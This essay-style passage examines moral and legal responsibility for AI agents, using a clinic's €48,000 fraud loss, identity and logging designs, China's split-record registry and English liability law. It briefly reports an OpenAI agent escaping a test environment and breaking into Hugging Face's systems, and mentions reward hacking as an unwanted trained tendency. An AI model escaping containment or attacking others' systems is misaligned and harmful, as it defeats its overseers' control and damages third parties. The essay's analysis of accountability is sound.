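The story shows only that people can shed some of their values. Most parents never chose to care about their children and could not stop if they tried. Yet a mother who lies to protect her son still seems responsible for the lie. Hakli and Mäkelä make their position harder to defend by adding that the source of the compulsion need not be an agent. Evolution then counts as a source, and it gave people many drives that they can't shed.

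They could instead require that another agent was the source. But in a later example of Mele's, a goddess called Diana assembles a zygote so that the man it becomes will do a particular thing thirty years later. Mele expects compatibilists to count this man as responsible if he grows up with normal self-control. If they are right, having a designer does not by itself rule out responsibility.

Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias suggested a better test in 2017, which looks for the factor that most reliably accounts for an action across a range of circumstances. For a manipulated person, this is the manipulator's intention. For anyone else, it is usually the person's own decision-making. The test gives different answers for different acts by an AI agent. If a vendor trained its agent to favour suppliers that pay the vendor a commission, the vendor's intention would best explain those purchases. But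 nobody at the vendor or the developer intended the agent to pay a fraudster, so their intentions explain the €48,000 payment poorly.

*Designing responsible agents* goes further and argues, against Hakli and Mäkelä, that designed agents can be responsible under all mainstream theories of responsibility. Even if they can, it remains open whether any existing agent is responsible.

Hakli and Mäkelä's third step also needs revising for agents built on language models. The reward function scores the model during training but is normally absent when the agent is at work. Its effect remains in the model's weights, the numbers that determine the model's output. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes training as a process that "bakes incentive-responses directly into the model's weights". An agent usually can't change these weights while it runs, so Hakli and Mäkelä could still say that it is stuck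 with them. But developers are more like parents than like the dean's brainwashers in one respect, because they choose a training process rather than each tendency it produces, and they sometimes get tendencies they never wanted, such as reward hacking.

The argument gives some reason to doubt that a designed agent could be responsible, but it doesn't prove that design rules out responsibility. The stronger reasons for not blaming today's agents concern what they can do now. The history of an agent's dispositions is more useful for explaining its behaviour and for identifying the people who could have formed it differently.

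### The stolen picture and the polluted river

A person can be responsible for remedying a past wrong without having formed anyone's dispositions, or even having been alive at the time. *Global Justice and Climate Change* (Miller 2009) describes a man who has a valuable picture in his hall and knows that his grandfather stole it. Nobody can blame him for the theft, but he prolongs the injustice by keeping the picture from the original owner's only surviving heir, and he ought to give it back.

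The argument depends on a "continuing agent", Miller's term for whoever connects the present with the past, in this case the family. It also depends on an original wrong. Miller thinks the argument fails if the grandfather took the picture because its owner refused to acknowledge a debt of about the same value.

People who cause damage can have a duty to repair it even if they did nothing wrong. If a polluter pours waste into a river with no reason to think it harmful, and evidence of lasting damage emerges later, Miller thinks the polluter is not to blame but must repair the damage or pay compensation. The duty may lapse if the link between the waste and the damage is very indirect, or if the process that produced the waste greatly benefited the wider community.

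### When nobody can trace the harm

The American political philosopher Iris Marion Young was interested in harms that result from the actions of thousands of people. *Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young 2005) discusses clothing factories where workers, often girls of 13 or 14, typically work ten to sixteen hours a day in peak seasons. The American retailer J.C. Penney had more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries. In the Philippines, its orders went through an importer, an exporter and a contractor before reaching the factories, which passed some of the work to people in their homes.

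Under what Young calls the liability model, an accuser must show that a particular party caused the harm by acting voluntarily and with adequate knowledge. She uses "liability" for moral blame as well as legal consequences. The model treats the harm as a departure from an acceptable normal state, and singling out the guilty party implies that others are blameless. Its main purpose is to punish past harm or obtain compensation for it. Young would still apply it to factory managers who break labour law, but managers can often truthfully say that competitors would undercut them if they paid more.

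Her social connection model applies to everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust process, including retailers and shoppers. They share a responsibility to change the process, even if nobody can trace what any one of them contributed to the outcome. They don't deserve blame for the outcome, and they can meet their responsibility only by acting together, for example by campaigning for better enforcement of labour standards. The workers share this responsibility too, since they have the strongest interest in change. Parties with more power over the process have more responsibility.

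*Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* (2014) objects that Young has found a new ground for holding people responsible, not a new type of responsibility. Young acknowledges a more practical difficulty. Most people take part in many unjust processes and can't work on all of them, and her model does not determine how much they owe to each. A company could therefore publicly accept its share of responsibility and do almost nothing.

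### Miller's six connections

Miller's own general theory is meant to identify who should put a bad situation right. He thinks it is "morally intolerable" (quoted by the philosopher Thom Brooks) to let suffering continue when somebody could relieve it, so we have to hold somebody responsible for doing so. To decide who, Miller looks for connections between possible helpers and those who need help. Dzah, in a thesis on the theory, describes it as weighing six connections equally and together. The definitions below follow Collins's *Distributing States' Duties* (2016), and the last column illustrates them with the clinic's loss.

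| Connection | Meaning | Who it might pick out in the clinic case |
|---|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | The party contributed to the situation | The fraudster, the vendor, the clinic |
| Outcome responsibility | The situation counts as a result of the party's own agency, even without blame | The vendor, for its update; the clinic, for its threshold |
| Moral responsibility | The party is to blame | The fraudster; others, depending on what they knew |
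| Capacity | The party is especially able to put things right | The vendor, which can restore the check |
| Benefit | The party gains from the situation | The fraudster; the vendor, if leaving the check off saves it money |
| Community | The party has a special relationship with whoever suffers | A hospital group, if the clinic belongs to one |

A party's capacity to help depends on both how effective its help would be and how great a burden helping would place on it. *The Capacity to Aid* (Ballivian, 2019) discusses this distinction, which comes from Miller. The developer may be the only party that can train the agent's model to be less likely to act on forged notices, but this could cost far more than €48,000. The vendor might be able to restore the check in an afternoon.

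In *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities*, Brooks objects that Miller's theory may let states that caused suffering, and are to blame for it, escape the duty to remedy it. The clinic case has the same problem if a hospital group can easily absorb the loss and a careless vendor can't. One answer is for the party that helps first to try to recover the cost later from the party at fault, but this works only if that party still exists and has money.

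### Training data, earlier versions and vanished companies

Young wrote about factories, and Miller mainly about nations. *Young's Social Connection Model and Corporate Responsibility* covers outsourcing, subcontracting and app-based platforms, which are closer to the AI industry. The applications to AI below are illustrations.

Suppose a developer copied a medical publisher's articles without permission and trained a model on them. Under the liability model, the publisher would have to show who copied what. A company that later bought the model and kept selling it would be a little like the man with the stolen picture. But the publisher still has its articles, and the buyer can't hand back what the model learned from them, so the remedy would have to be payment or retraining. The comparison fails entirely if the copying wasn't wrong.

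Young's model better fits the case of workers who label training examples for very low pay through a chain of contractors. Nobody could trace a particular payment by the clinic's agent to one worker's labels. But the developer, the vendor and the clinic all help keep this hiring arrangement going, and the developer has the most power to change it.

Earlier model versions raise the question of whether people are responsible for later harm if their contributions were harmless at the time. Miller imagines ten travellers who have hired one camel to carry their bags. The first bags do no harm, but everyone can predict that the other travellers will have to add theirs and that the camel will then collapse. All ten therefore share responsibility for the collapse. Miller thinks early emitters of greenhouse gases were in a different position, because they knew little about the climate and later generations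 could have cut their own emissions.

A developer that trains a new model on an older model's output may pass on a flaw that was harmless in the older model, perhaps because that model could answer questions but not make payments. If the developer knew of the flaw and already planned to build agents that make payments, it was like the travellers. If it had no reason to expect the flaw or to foresee building such agents, it was more like the early emitters.

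Companies can also disappear. If investors buy all the vendor's shares, the vendor is still the same company and remains responsible for what it did. If a rival buys only the software and the vendor then dissolves, the company that acted no longer exists, though the rival may still benefit from what it did. Many of the companies that emitted greenhouse gases no longer exist either, so Miller holds nations responsible instead, because their members inherit both the benefits and the burdens of what earlier generations did. Software vendors don't share a membership of that kind, so it would be hard to hold the other vendors responsible in the same way.

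### What the records can establish

| Record | What it can help to show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Training and fine-tuning records: data, reward criteria, test results before and after | How the agent came to have a disposition | Whether anyone foresaw the disposition or should have |
| Version lineage: the model, software and settings that went into each release | When a disposition or a change first appeared | Who must answer for the release |
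| Data provenance: where each dataset came from, when and on what terms | Whose material or labour contributed | Whether using it was wrong, and whether it affected a particular act |
| Corporate succession: company registers, sale contracts, lists of transferred debts | Which existing company continues an earlier one or took on its obligations | What the earlier company did to the agent |

Even a complete version lineage does not settle who must answer today. It might show that release 7 used a certain model and removed a certain check, and that a certain engineer approved it, but the engineer may since have left and the company may have dissolved. A surviving party has to answer only if something connects it to that release, such as a contract, a rule of law, a role or one of Miller's connections. None of these can be established just by tracing which version came from which. A lineage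 can also list far too many people, since dozens may have worked on each release.

Conversely, someone may have to answer for an agent even when no one can trace its lineage. Suppose the clinic had bought its agent from a vendor that closed down and left no records. The clinic would still have to answer to the unpaid supplier because it put the agent to work, and not knowing how the agent came to behave as it did would not excuse the clinic.

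### The update and the underlying model

The agent tended to believe forged notices, and the vendor's update switched off a check that had kept this tendency from doing harm. The update did not make the tendency stronger, so it can explain why the payment went through but not why the agent accepted the new bank details. The agent may have accepted them because of how the developer trained it or how the vendor instructed it, months or years earlier.

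Investigators could separate these two influences by rerunning the agent without the vendor's instructions. Suppose it pays in 90 of 100 runs with the instruction to keep supplier records up to date without troubling staff, and in 40 of 100 without it. The vendor's wording would then account for a large part of the tendency, and the developer's training would probably account for much of the rest. To find out what in the training was responsible, investigators would need the developer's fine-tuning records and an earlier version of the model to compare, and the clinic is unlikely to have either.

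If Hakli and Mäkelä are right, the agent isn't responsible for a tendency that others gave it, but this doesn't make the developer blameworthy. If the developer could not have known that its training made the model too ready to act on such notices, it would be like Miller's polluter, who has to repair damage he could not have foreseen. But it could appeal to Miller's exception for indirect damage, because the vendor's instructions, the update, the clinic's threshold and the fraud all came between the training and the loss. The vendor would find it much harder to use this exception for its update.

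The clinic set its threshold while the check was working, so the threshold became dangerous only when combined with the update. Software vendors often change their products, so the clinic could have predicted that the check might one day fail or disappear. In that respect the clinic is like the travellers who loaded the camel early. Unlike the later travellers, though, the vendor had an alternative, which was to leave the check on.

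Now suppose the vendor sold its software to a rival a week after the payment and then dissolved. The release history is complete and shows who approved the update. The rival's capacity to change the code and its benefit from the customers are both reasons for it to restore the check. They are weaker reasons for it to repay the €48,000, because it neither released the update nor gained from the payment. Unless the rival took on the vendor's debts, the clinic may have to bear the loss.

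## Tracing an act to an agent, and the agent to a legal person

A company has to answer for an agent's act only if somebody can connect the company to the act. In the clinic case this looks easy, because the €48,000 left the clinic's bank account. It is harder when a stranger's agent did the harm, or when a company runs hundreds of agents and needs to know which one acted and on whose instructions.

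Legal answerability requires linking the act to a particular agent, and that agent to its principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) treats these links as separate pieces of evidence that a legal proceeding puts together. The principal must be a legal person, meaning a human being or an organisation that others can sue, because an agent can't be a defendant.

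Either link can be established without the other. A shop may know from its records that agent 4417 placed an order but not know who runs the agent. Or a company may admit that an order came from one of its forty purchasing agents but be unable to tell which. In the second case, the shop probably doesn't need to know which agent it was, since it can bill the company, but the company can't find the fault until it knows which agent to examine.

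A completed trace identifies someone to question, but it doesn't show that the principal did anything wrong or that the agent's act caused the harm. Establishing causation may require rerunning the agent.

### Identifiers, signatures and delegation

An agent identifier is a name or number that belongs to only one agent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends a separate identifier for every running copy of an agent. An identifier that covered a whole product would not show which copy had acted. The identifier should also stay the same over time, so the log has to record software versions separately. The clinic's agent would have had the same identifier before and after the update that switched off its check.

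An identifier alone is weak evidence, because another program can copy it. A digital signature is harder to fake. The agent holds a private key, which is a long secret number, and uses it to compute a signature for each message or payment instruction. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature came from that private key and that nobody has changed the message since.

A signature proves only that someone used the key. If a thief copies the key, or two agents share it, the signature doesn't show who signed. In the Chinese identity system that He and colleagues describe, when an agent starts helper agents through the same connection, they all sign with its key, so a trace leads to the group and not to the helper that acted.

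Designers also have to choose how much of an agent's activity to sign. If the agent proves its identity only once per session, the bank can show that the agent connected at 10:02 but may struggle to show which of the session's instructions came from it. Signing each call or message provides stronger evidence but also gives each service a more detailed history of what the agent does.

Identifiers and signatures connect an act to an agent. To connect the agent to a principal, someone has to record who authorised it and for what. A delegation credential records this in a signed statement that names the party giving the authority and the agent receiving it, lists the acts covered, and sets any limits and an expiry date.

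When one agent passes work to another, the credentials form a chain. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a design for enforcing rules on agents while they run, requires that authority can shrink along this chain but never grow. Suppose a hospital's finance director can pay any supplier up to €200,000. She authorises a purchasing agent to pay approved suppliers up to €50,000, and that agent passes a task to a second agent that handles only laboratory supplies. The second agent can then pay only approved suppliers, only for laboratory supplies, and only up to €50,000. These limits should hold even if the second agent's banking login would allow more, so the payment tool must check the whole chain and not just the login.

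Authority can also change during a task. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company lets its agent spend $20,000 on servers, then corrects the limit to $10,000 while the agent is still negotiating. But the agent checked its authority only at the start, and it closes a deal above the new limit. Anyone who read only the original credential would think the purchase was authorised. The agent should therefore check its authority again just before it commits to anything, and the log should record the result.

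### What one log entry should record

Besanson proposes that an agent's log record six fields for every action. The last column below shows what a good log might have recorded for the clinic's payment.

| Field | What it records | The clinic's payment |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of principals and agents | Everyone from the original principal down to the agent that acted | The clinic, then its purchasing agent |
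| Planner | The agent that chose the action | The purchasing agent |
| Executor | The agent that called the tool | The purchasing agent |
| Tool | The tool that carried out the action | The bank payment tool |
| Authority | What the whole chain permitted at that moment | Payments to suppliers, with human approval above €50,000 |
| Rules evaluated | Each rule the system actually tested, with the result | Approval threshold: not reached. No result for the bank-details check |

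Here the same agent plans and makes the purchase, but in larger systems one agent often decides what to buy and another places the order. An investigator would also need to know the time, the amount, the payee, and the versions of the model and the vendor's software.

The last field would have been the most useful one at the clinic, but only to a reader who knew what was missing, because a check that is switched off produces no result and is easy to overlook. Besanson therefore wants auditors to be able to work out which rules applied to each action as well as which ones ran. A simple program could compare the two before each payment. At the clinic, it would have found that a rule about changed bank details applied but had not run, and it could have held the payment.

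A log is also poor evidence if the people under investigation can rewrite it. In a common design for a tamper-evident log, each entry includes a short fingerprint computed from the entry before it. If someone at the clinic edited the payment entry to show that a manager had approved the payment, the entry would no longer match the fingerprint in the next one. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute every later fingerprint, so the clinic should regularly give the latest fingerprint to an outsider, such as its auditor.

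These fingerprints reveal later changes, but they can't show that an entry was true when the system wrote it or that the system logged everything. Reid and colleagues make a similar point about signed records, which commit an organisation to its account of events but don't prove that the account is true.

### How the links break

Reid and colleagues use the term "principal attribution failure" for cases where investigators have identified the agent at fault but can't connect it to an accountable principal. One common cause is shared credentials, where the agent acts through an account that serves several principals or that nobody has linked to a principal.

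This was the problem at the clinic, where the log records only the shared service account. The shared account also weakens the link from act to agent, because the entry would look the same if another program had made the payment. In a real case, investigators would have to rule that out by comparing the bank's record with the agent's message history, and perhaps with the developer's record of calls to its model.

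The clinic is easy to identify because it is a legal person and the money came from its account, so the unpaid supplier knows whom to ask. Questions internal to the clinic are harder to answer, such as who gave the agent the power to pay and on what terms. The clinic has a named owner on record for the agent, but the log doesn't link the shared account to that record. This is easy to fix. Reid and colleagues recommend giving each agent its own account in the system that already controls staff access, and they note that mature standards for doing so exist.

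Tracing can fail in the same way when an agent has its own account but serves several principals. Suppose three clinics had shared the purchasing agent, and the log recorded what it ordered but not for whom. Investigators would know which agent had acted but not which clinic it had acted for. To prevent this, the log has to record the principal for each task.

Some tasks have several principals at once. Besanson's example is an agent that supports clinical decisions for a patient, a clinician and an institution. The designers must declare in advance whether an action needs authority from all the principals or only one. By default, Besanson requires authority from all, but an emergency rule might let any senior clinician authorise an exception. The log must then record which clinician did so, or each can later say that another clinician did it.

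Sometimes no identity record exists. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) lists 37 risks in how organisations manage the identities of AI systems, including agents that staff set up outside the official process, with no documented owner, and agents that keep running after the project they served has ended. An abandoned agent may still have an owner on record who left the company years ago.

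A log can also be complete and still be hard to follow. A request passes through several agents, each of which logs its own step, until nobody can see how the last act relates to what the original principal asked for. Besanson calls this attribution dilution. The problem is worse if the coordinating agent keeps only a summary, such as "the agent decided to reorder". Besanson proposes storing the records as a tree, with each agent's full record attached to the step that called it.

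Records are often hard to link across organisations. The vendor has the release history, the clinic has the payment log, and the developer has the log of calls to the model. If each identifies the agent differently, an investigator may be unable to show that all three sets of records concern the same agent. Reid and colleagues suggest that organisations whose agents deal with each other agree on a common identifier system and a shared log that none of them can alter unnoticed.

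### What 98% and 90% add up to

Suppose a company can link 98% of its agents' acts to a particular agent, and 90% of its agents to a principal. If the failures are independent, and agents without a known principal are as active as the rest, about 88% of acts can be traced to a principal (0.98 × 0.90 = 0.882). Out of 10,000 acts, 200 can't be traced to an agent, 980 can be traced to an agent but not to a principal, and 8,820 can be traced to both.

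The company should work on its ownership records first. Linking 98% of agents to a principal would raise the share of acts it can trace to a principal from 88% to 96%, while identifying the agent every time would raise it only to 90%.

The assumption of independence makes little difference to the average. If every act without an identified agent came from an agent without a known principal, 90% of acts could be traced to a principal. A bigger problem is that agents without a known principal may cause a disproportionate share of the harm, since anyone planning a fraud has good reason to avoid registering an agent. If such agents were behind half of all harmful acts, only 49% of harmful acts could be traced to a principal (0.98 × 0.50), even though the company could still truthfully report 88% for all acts.

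### Finding the owner of an unknown agent

In 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, while OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity in the test. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Ben Chayim and colleagues, 2026) reports that it became clear who was behind the attack only when the two investigations connected. Hugging Face had no standard way to identify OpenAI from the attack traffic.

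Chocron and colleagues think this problem is general. The victim can see what the agent did but not which account it was using. Most capable agents rely on a model that another company hosts. That company can identify the account, but it can't see what the agent did in the outside world.

They propose a protocol to connect the two. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, places distinctive content where the agent will read it and notes the time. It then asks hosts to search their logs for that content within a narrow time window. The content might be an unusual reference code in a customer-service message, or a combination of ordinary features, such as a certain topic and tone, which can survive when software rewords or summarises the text.

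The researchers tested the method on conversations, web pages and security exercises. When operators were not trying to avoid detection, a search for exact codes found every code planted in the conversations and security exercises. On web pages, some codes disappeared when other software summarised the page before the agent's model saw it.

For combinations of five features, the method found 96% to 97% of the marked sessions. It also wrongly matched 1.5% of unmarked conversations, 3.6% of unmarked security sessions and 10.6% of unmarked web pages. Even at the lowest of these rates, a host with 10,000 unrelated conversations active during the window would get about 150 false matches along with the right one. With nine features and a stricter threshold, false matches fell to 0.2%, or about 20 conversations in 10,000, but the method found only 79% of the marked sessions. Chocron and colleagues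 therefore treat the output as a ranked list for people to review, which narrows the search but does not identify the session.

These laboratory tests used generated conversations, archived web pages and purpose-built exercises, so they can't show how well the search would work on a host's live logs. An operator who expects a search can also make it less reliable, though doing so usually makes the agent worse at its job.

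The protocol doesn't cover agents whose models run entirely on hardware the operator controls. It also works only if hosts keep logs and are willing to search them. Even then, it identifies only an account, which must still be matched to a legal person. In the clinic case, searching the developer's logs for the wording of the forged notice would probably lead to the vendor, which built the agent on the developer's model and is likely to hold the account. Someone would then need the vendor's customer records to identify the clinic.

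### The privacy objection

No one would need to search for an agent's owner if every agent carried its owner's name. Companies selling identity systems for agents commonly treat "no anonymous agents" as a basic requirement, according to He et al.

The objection is that people have good reasons not to give their names to everyone their agents deal with. A woman who sends an agent to compare prices at several fertility clinics may not want any of them to know who she is. He and colleagues argue that individuals and small businesses have a legitimate interest in this privacy, and that online platforms have repeatedly used people's identities to gain power over them. Agents make the problem worse, because one agent can contact hundreds of services in a day and each can keep a record.

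One reply is that an untraceable agent gives its owner immunity. He and colleagues add that no major jurisdiction allows untraceable financial or contractual dealings at scale, apart from cash. This argument is persuasive for payments and contracts, but less so for asking a price or reading a web page, which people do anonymously every day. It supports a rule that agents must be traceable when they do something with legal consequences, which would not apply to the woman's enquiries.

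Another reply is that an agent can be traceable without revealing its owner to everyone it meets. Under the protocol from Chocron et al., nobody has to register in advance, and the host looks for an account only after an authorised request. The European Union's digital identity wallet instead lets people choose what to disclose in each transaction. One objection from He et al. is that a person who has caused harm can then choose to disclose nothing.

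A third design encrypts the owner's identity so that several keyholders must co-operate to reveal it. He and his colleagues concede this would protect people against abuse better than the system they helped to build. But they doubt that a whole country could easily manage the keys, and they expect the state would in practice appoint the keyholders anyway.

### China's split record

The system that He and colleagues describe is a national identity layer for AI agents in China, and they work for organisations involved in it. The system links each registered agent to a verified principal but hides the principal's identity from every company the agent deals with. They call the method split-knowledge binding, because two government agencies each hold half of the link.

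A person first proves their identity, with a face check, to a service run by the Ministry of Public Security. The service sends the State Information Center, an institution under China's economic planning agency, a reference number and confirmation that the person is real, but no name. The person then registers each agent with the Center. Linking an agent to a named person therefore requires both the Center's record of which agents go with the number and the ministry's record of whose number it is. For companies, a national register of organisations takes the ministry's place.

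When the agent uses a service that requires accountability, it presents proof that it has a verified principal. The service keeps the proof, which links the act to the agent, but receives neither the principal's name nor the reference number. To trace the agent to its principal, a legal authority orders the Center to hand over the number and then the ministry to hand over the matching name, and no one else sees both.

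Splitting the records between agencies is safer than keeping a single database, because a thief or a corrupt official at one agency would get only the names or only the agents, and couldn't match them. But it also means that victims can't find out for themselves who harmed them. A supplier that lost a small sum to an anonymous agent would have to persuade the authorities that the case was worth a trace.

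He and colleagues wrote while the system was in internal testing, with a public launch scheduled for the third quarter of 2026. They therefore have no figures on how many people use it or how often the authorities trace someone, and they warn that the government may not let them publish all such figures later. Registration is voluntary under the law they describe, but people may have little choice if most services require it.

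The most important caveat He and colleagues acknowledge is that both agencies belong to the state, and Chinese authorities can lawfully compel them to disclose what they hold. No technical barrier would stop an improper order. The system doesn't notify people when someone has traced them, and since each agency logs only its own half of a trace, no single body can currently check the whole trace for abuse. The Center can also block a person's agents if the government formally requests it, and He and colleagues could not say what right of appeal that person would have.

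Security researchers have argued since the 1990s against building government access into communication systems, warning that it creates an attractive target for attackers, makes systems dangerously complex and sets a precedent for more surveillance. He and colleagues claim that the split record addresses the concern about a single target and partly addresses the one about complexity, but they admit that it does not address the one about precedent.

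The paper concludes that the design is defensible only where something credibly constrains the tracing authority, and it takes no position on whether that is true in China. This is candid but leaves the main question open. The split record protects a shopkeeper who worries about what platforms will do with her name, but it offers very little to a dissident who worries about the police.

### Whether legal force requires a name

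He and colleagues also compare four ways people can try to make agents accountable: watching what they do, giving them public reputations, preventing harmful acts, and tracing acts to a definite legal person. They argue that only tracing carries legal force when an agent commits fraud, causes injury or breaks a contract. A victim may have a complete recording of what an anonymous agent did and still have nobody to sue.

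This is right about damages and punishment, but the law can do other things without identifying the person responsible. Under the Chinese system, officials can have an agent's credentials revoked, so that services refuse its calls, without anyone learning who its principal is. English courts can freeze money held by "persons unknown". Victims can also sometimes get compensation without finding the wrongdoer. In the United Kingdom, someone injured by a hit-and-run driver can claim from a body that motor insurers fund, and a government could set up something similar for harm by untraceable agents.

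Identifying the party is not enough for a legal remedy either, although He and colleagues list tracing as sufficient. If the clinic traced its loss to the vendor's update, it would still have to prove that the vendor had broken a contract or some other legal duty. But anyone who wants the party at fault to pay, or wants a court to punish it, does have to find out who that party is.

### Straw principals

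Even a perfect trace can lead to the wrong person. Suppose the fraudster had used an AI agent to send the clinic the forged notices, and had paid a student €200 to register the agent in her name. Every signature would be valid and the logs would be intact, but the trace would end with the student, who had never heard of the clinic.

The student is a straw principal, a real person whose identity stands behind an agent that someone else controls. Fraudsters can recruit such people with money or threats, or trick them into completing an identity check. Better cryptography doesn't help, because the registration is technically genuine. Systems requiring real names have regularly produced black markets in verified accounts, as He and colleagues point out, and they expect the same in China. Their system makes this easier because it checks a person's identity only once, so the student could go on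 to register hundreds of agents.

The student may still be worth questioning. If she took the money, she has her own conduct to explain, and she may know who paid her. If someone used her identity without her knowledge, she should be able to clear herself, though she may find that hard when every record points to her. Investigators risk stopping at the first name they reach, as the authorities did with the safety driver in Arizona. They can get further by looking at who paid for the agent, who gave it instructions and who received the €48,000. The bank account it went to may not reveal who received it, since the fraudster could have paid someone else to open the account.

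Straw principals also inflate the success rate of tracing, because a trace that ends with a straw counts as a success. If 5% of the 8,820 successful traces in the earlier example ended this way, 441 would have led to the wrong person, and the true success rate would be about 84%.

Repeating the identity check for each new agent would make straw principals harder to use, but it would also make more trouble for honest users. A registry could instead look for unusual patterns, such as a student with three hundred purchasing agents. Neither measure would catch a company that registers its agents through a shell company with no money. An organisation can also unintentionally create something close to a straw principal by putting an agent in the name of an employee who has no power to change it or switch it off.

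## Legal answerability: who can be sued and what must be proved

If the trace succeeds, the clinic learns the names of the vendor and the model's developer. To recover the €48,000 from either, it also needs a cause of action, a legal rule that entitles it to a remedy if it can prove certain facts. These rules differ in whether they require proof of carelessness, and in whether they cover lost money or only injury and damaged property.

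An AI agent is not a legal person, so every claim has to be brought against a human being or an organisation.

The best guide to these claims in English law is the legal statement that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published in July 2026, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. In it, Lavy, Munden and colleagues conclude that existing law can deal with most AI harm that nobody intended. The statement binds no court, but very few cases about AI have reached the courts, and Mishcon de Reya, in *AI and liability* (2026), expects judges to find it persuasive. The taskforce's chairman, Sir Geoffrey Vos, is one of the country's most senior judges. But part of the taskforce's job is to promote the use of English law, so its confidence that the law needs little change is unsurprising.

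### Contract

Businesses that supply AI agents to each other normally have a contract, in which they can agree who bears which risk, what the software must achieve and how much anyone pays if it fails. In *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, Whittaker, a solicitor who belonged to the expert group that advised on the statement, describes contract as the main way of allocating liability between such businesses.

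The wording of the contract determines what a claimant has to prove. If a vendor promises that its agent will never pay into a changed account without verifying the change, the customer need only prove that the agent did so. If the vendor promises only reasonable skill and care, the customer must prove that the vendor was careless. A supplier with an unpaid invoice has the easiest claim, because it can sue the customer for the price, and the customer's mistaken payment to someone else is no defense.

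A contract can also leave the loss with the customer. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan Chase has warned that customers who give an agent their login details will bear any losses.

### Negligence

People who have no contract with the party they blame usually have to sue for negligence. They must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person in that position would have, and thereby caused foreseeable harm.

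According to Whittaker, the statement treats careless users of AI and developers of narrowly targeted applications as likely to be liable. Developers of general-purpose models will usually not be liable for uses that they could not foresee or that nobody had tested properly. But Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* highlights the statement's point that developers are more likely to be liable the more their systems can do without human input.

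These points conflict when a company sells a general-purpose model and advertises it for running agents. Foreseeability probably resolves the conflict, because a developer that markets its model for making payments can hardly claim that this use was unforeseeable.

Professionals can be negligent by using AI badly or by failing to use it when a competent colleague would have. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) notes that the *Bolam* test still applies to doctors. Under that test, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have acted the same way.

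English negligence law readily compensates people for injury and damaged property, but not usually for pure economic loss, which is lost money that follows from neither. The main exception is for defendants who took on responsibility to the claimant for a task, as an accountant does for a client. A company that trained a model for thousands of unknown businesses has usually not taken on that responsibility, which also limits negligence claims over agents that handle money.

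### Why nobody is vicariously liable for software

The statement concludes that vicarious liability, which makes employers pay for their employees' wrongs, can't make anyone liable for the acts of an AI system. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) explains that the rule makes one person liable for another person's tort, a civil wrong such as negligence. Software is not a person, so it can't commit a tort.

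This reading of the rule is sound, but it has the odd result that a clinic may owe less to the people it harms if it replaces a clerk with software. Suppose a clinic's purchasing clerk carelessly orders a cleaning fluid that is ten times too strong, and it burns a visitor. The clinic has to compensate the visitor, however carefully it chose and trained the clerk. If an AI agent places the same order, the visitor has to show that the clinic or one of its staff was careless, for example in setting up the agent.

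### Duties that nobody can delegate

Non-delegable duties close part of this gap. A party with such a duty can pass the work to others but remains liable if they do it badly. For example, employers owe their staff a safe system of work, and hospitals owe their patients safe treatment. According to Mishcon de Reya, the statement concludes that a party with such a duty is likely to be liable if an AI system causes the harm the party had to prevent, even if the party was not negligent in allowing the use of AI.

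Vicarious liability depends on somebody else's wrong, while a non-delegable duty belongs to the hospital itself. If the patient doesn't get safe treatment, the hospital has broken its own duty. It can't avoid liability by showing that the developer of the AI tool was at fault, though it may seek a contribution from the developer, as Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) points out.

The leading case is *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), in which a ten-year-old girl suffered a brain injury during a school swimming lesson that a contractor had provided. The Supreme Court held that the council owed her a non-delegable duty and set a test with five parts:

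1. The claimant is especially vulnerable or dependent.
2. She is in the defendant's care, and the defendant has a duty to protect her.
3. She has no control over how the defendant performs that duty.
4. The defendant has passed to someone else a task that is central to the duty.
5. That other party has performed the task negligently.

The fifth part is hard to apply to software, because in law an AI system can't be negligent. If a hospital, its vendor and the developer were all careful and a dosing agent still made a terrible mistake, a court would have to extend the test to find for the patient, for example by asking whether the same mistake would have been negligent if a human had made it. The taskforce's view that the hospital would probably be liable is a prediction about what courts will do.

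*New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) points out that these duties are also rare. An agent that pays invoices will seldom come under one.

### How far agency law fits software

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as agents in the legal sense. A legal agent must be a person, who acts for another person (the principal) and can bind the principal to contracts. The *Restatement* requires both to consent to the relationship, and the agent to act under the principal's control.

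Contracts made by a company's software nevertheless bind the company. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), a model law that almost every American state has adopted, provides that "electronic agents", meaning only automated tools, can form a contract even if no human reviewed it. The company is bound because it put the tool to work, much as a vending machine's owner is bound by the machine's sales.

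Some of agency law transfers well to AI agents. Suppose a manager privately tells a company's human buyer to spend no more than €10,000, and she agrees to a purchase for €12,000. The company must honour the deal if it had led the seller to believe she could make it. Lawyers call this apparent authority. It protects sellers who can't see a company's internal instructions, and sellers who deal with software need the same protection.

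Other parts of agency law depend on the agent being a person. A human agent owes her principal loyalty and may have to repay money she lost by disobeying instructions. If she claims an authority she doesn't have, she can be personally liable to the third party she dealt with. Software can't owe or pay anything, so these losses fall on the principal or the third party unless a contract shifts them to the vendor.

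Proving what a party knew is another difficulty. If a human agent learns something relevant while doing her job, the law often treats her principal as knowing it too. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led a company's trading program to sell at about 250 times the market price. To decide whether the company had known that the buyers were making a mistake, most of the judges in Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer had in mind when he wrote the program, because the program followed fixed rules. This approach would work poorly for an agent built on a language model, since nobody writes a rule for each deal. The taskforce's statement doesn't help here because it doesn't cover how AI forms contracts.

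### *Moffatt v Air Canada*

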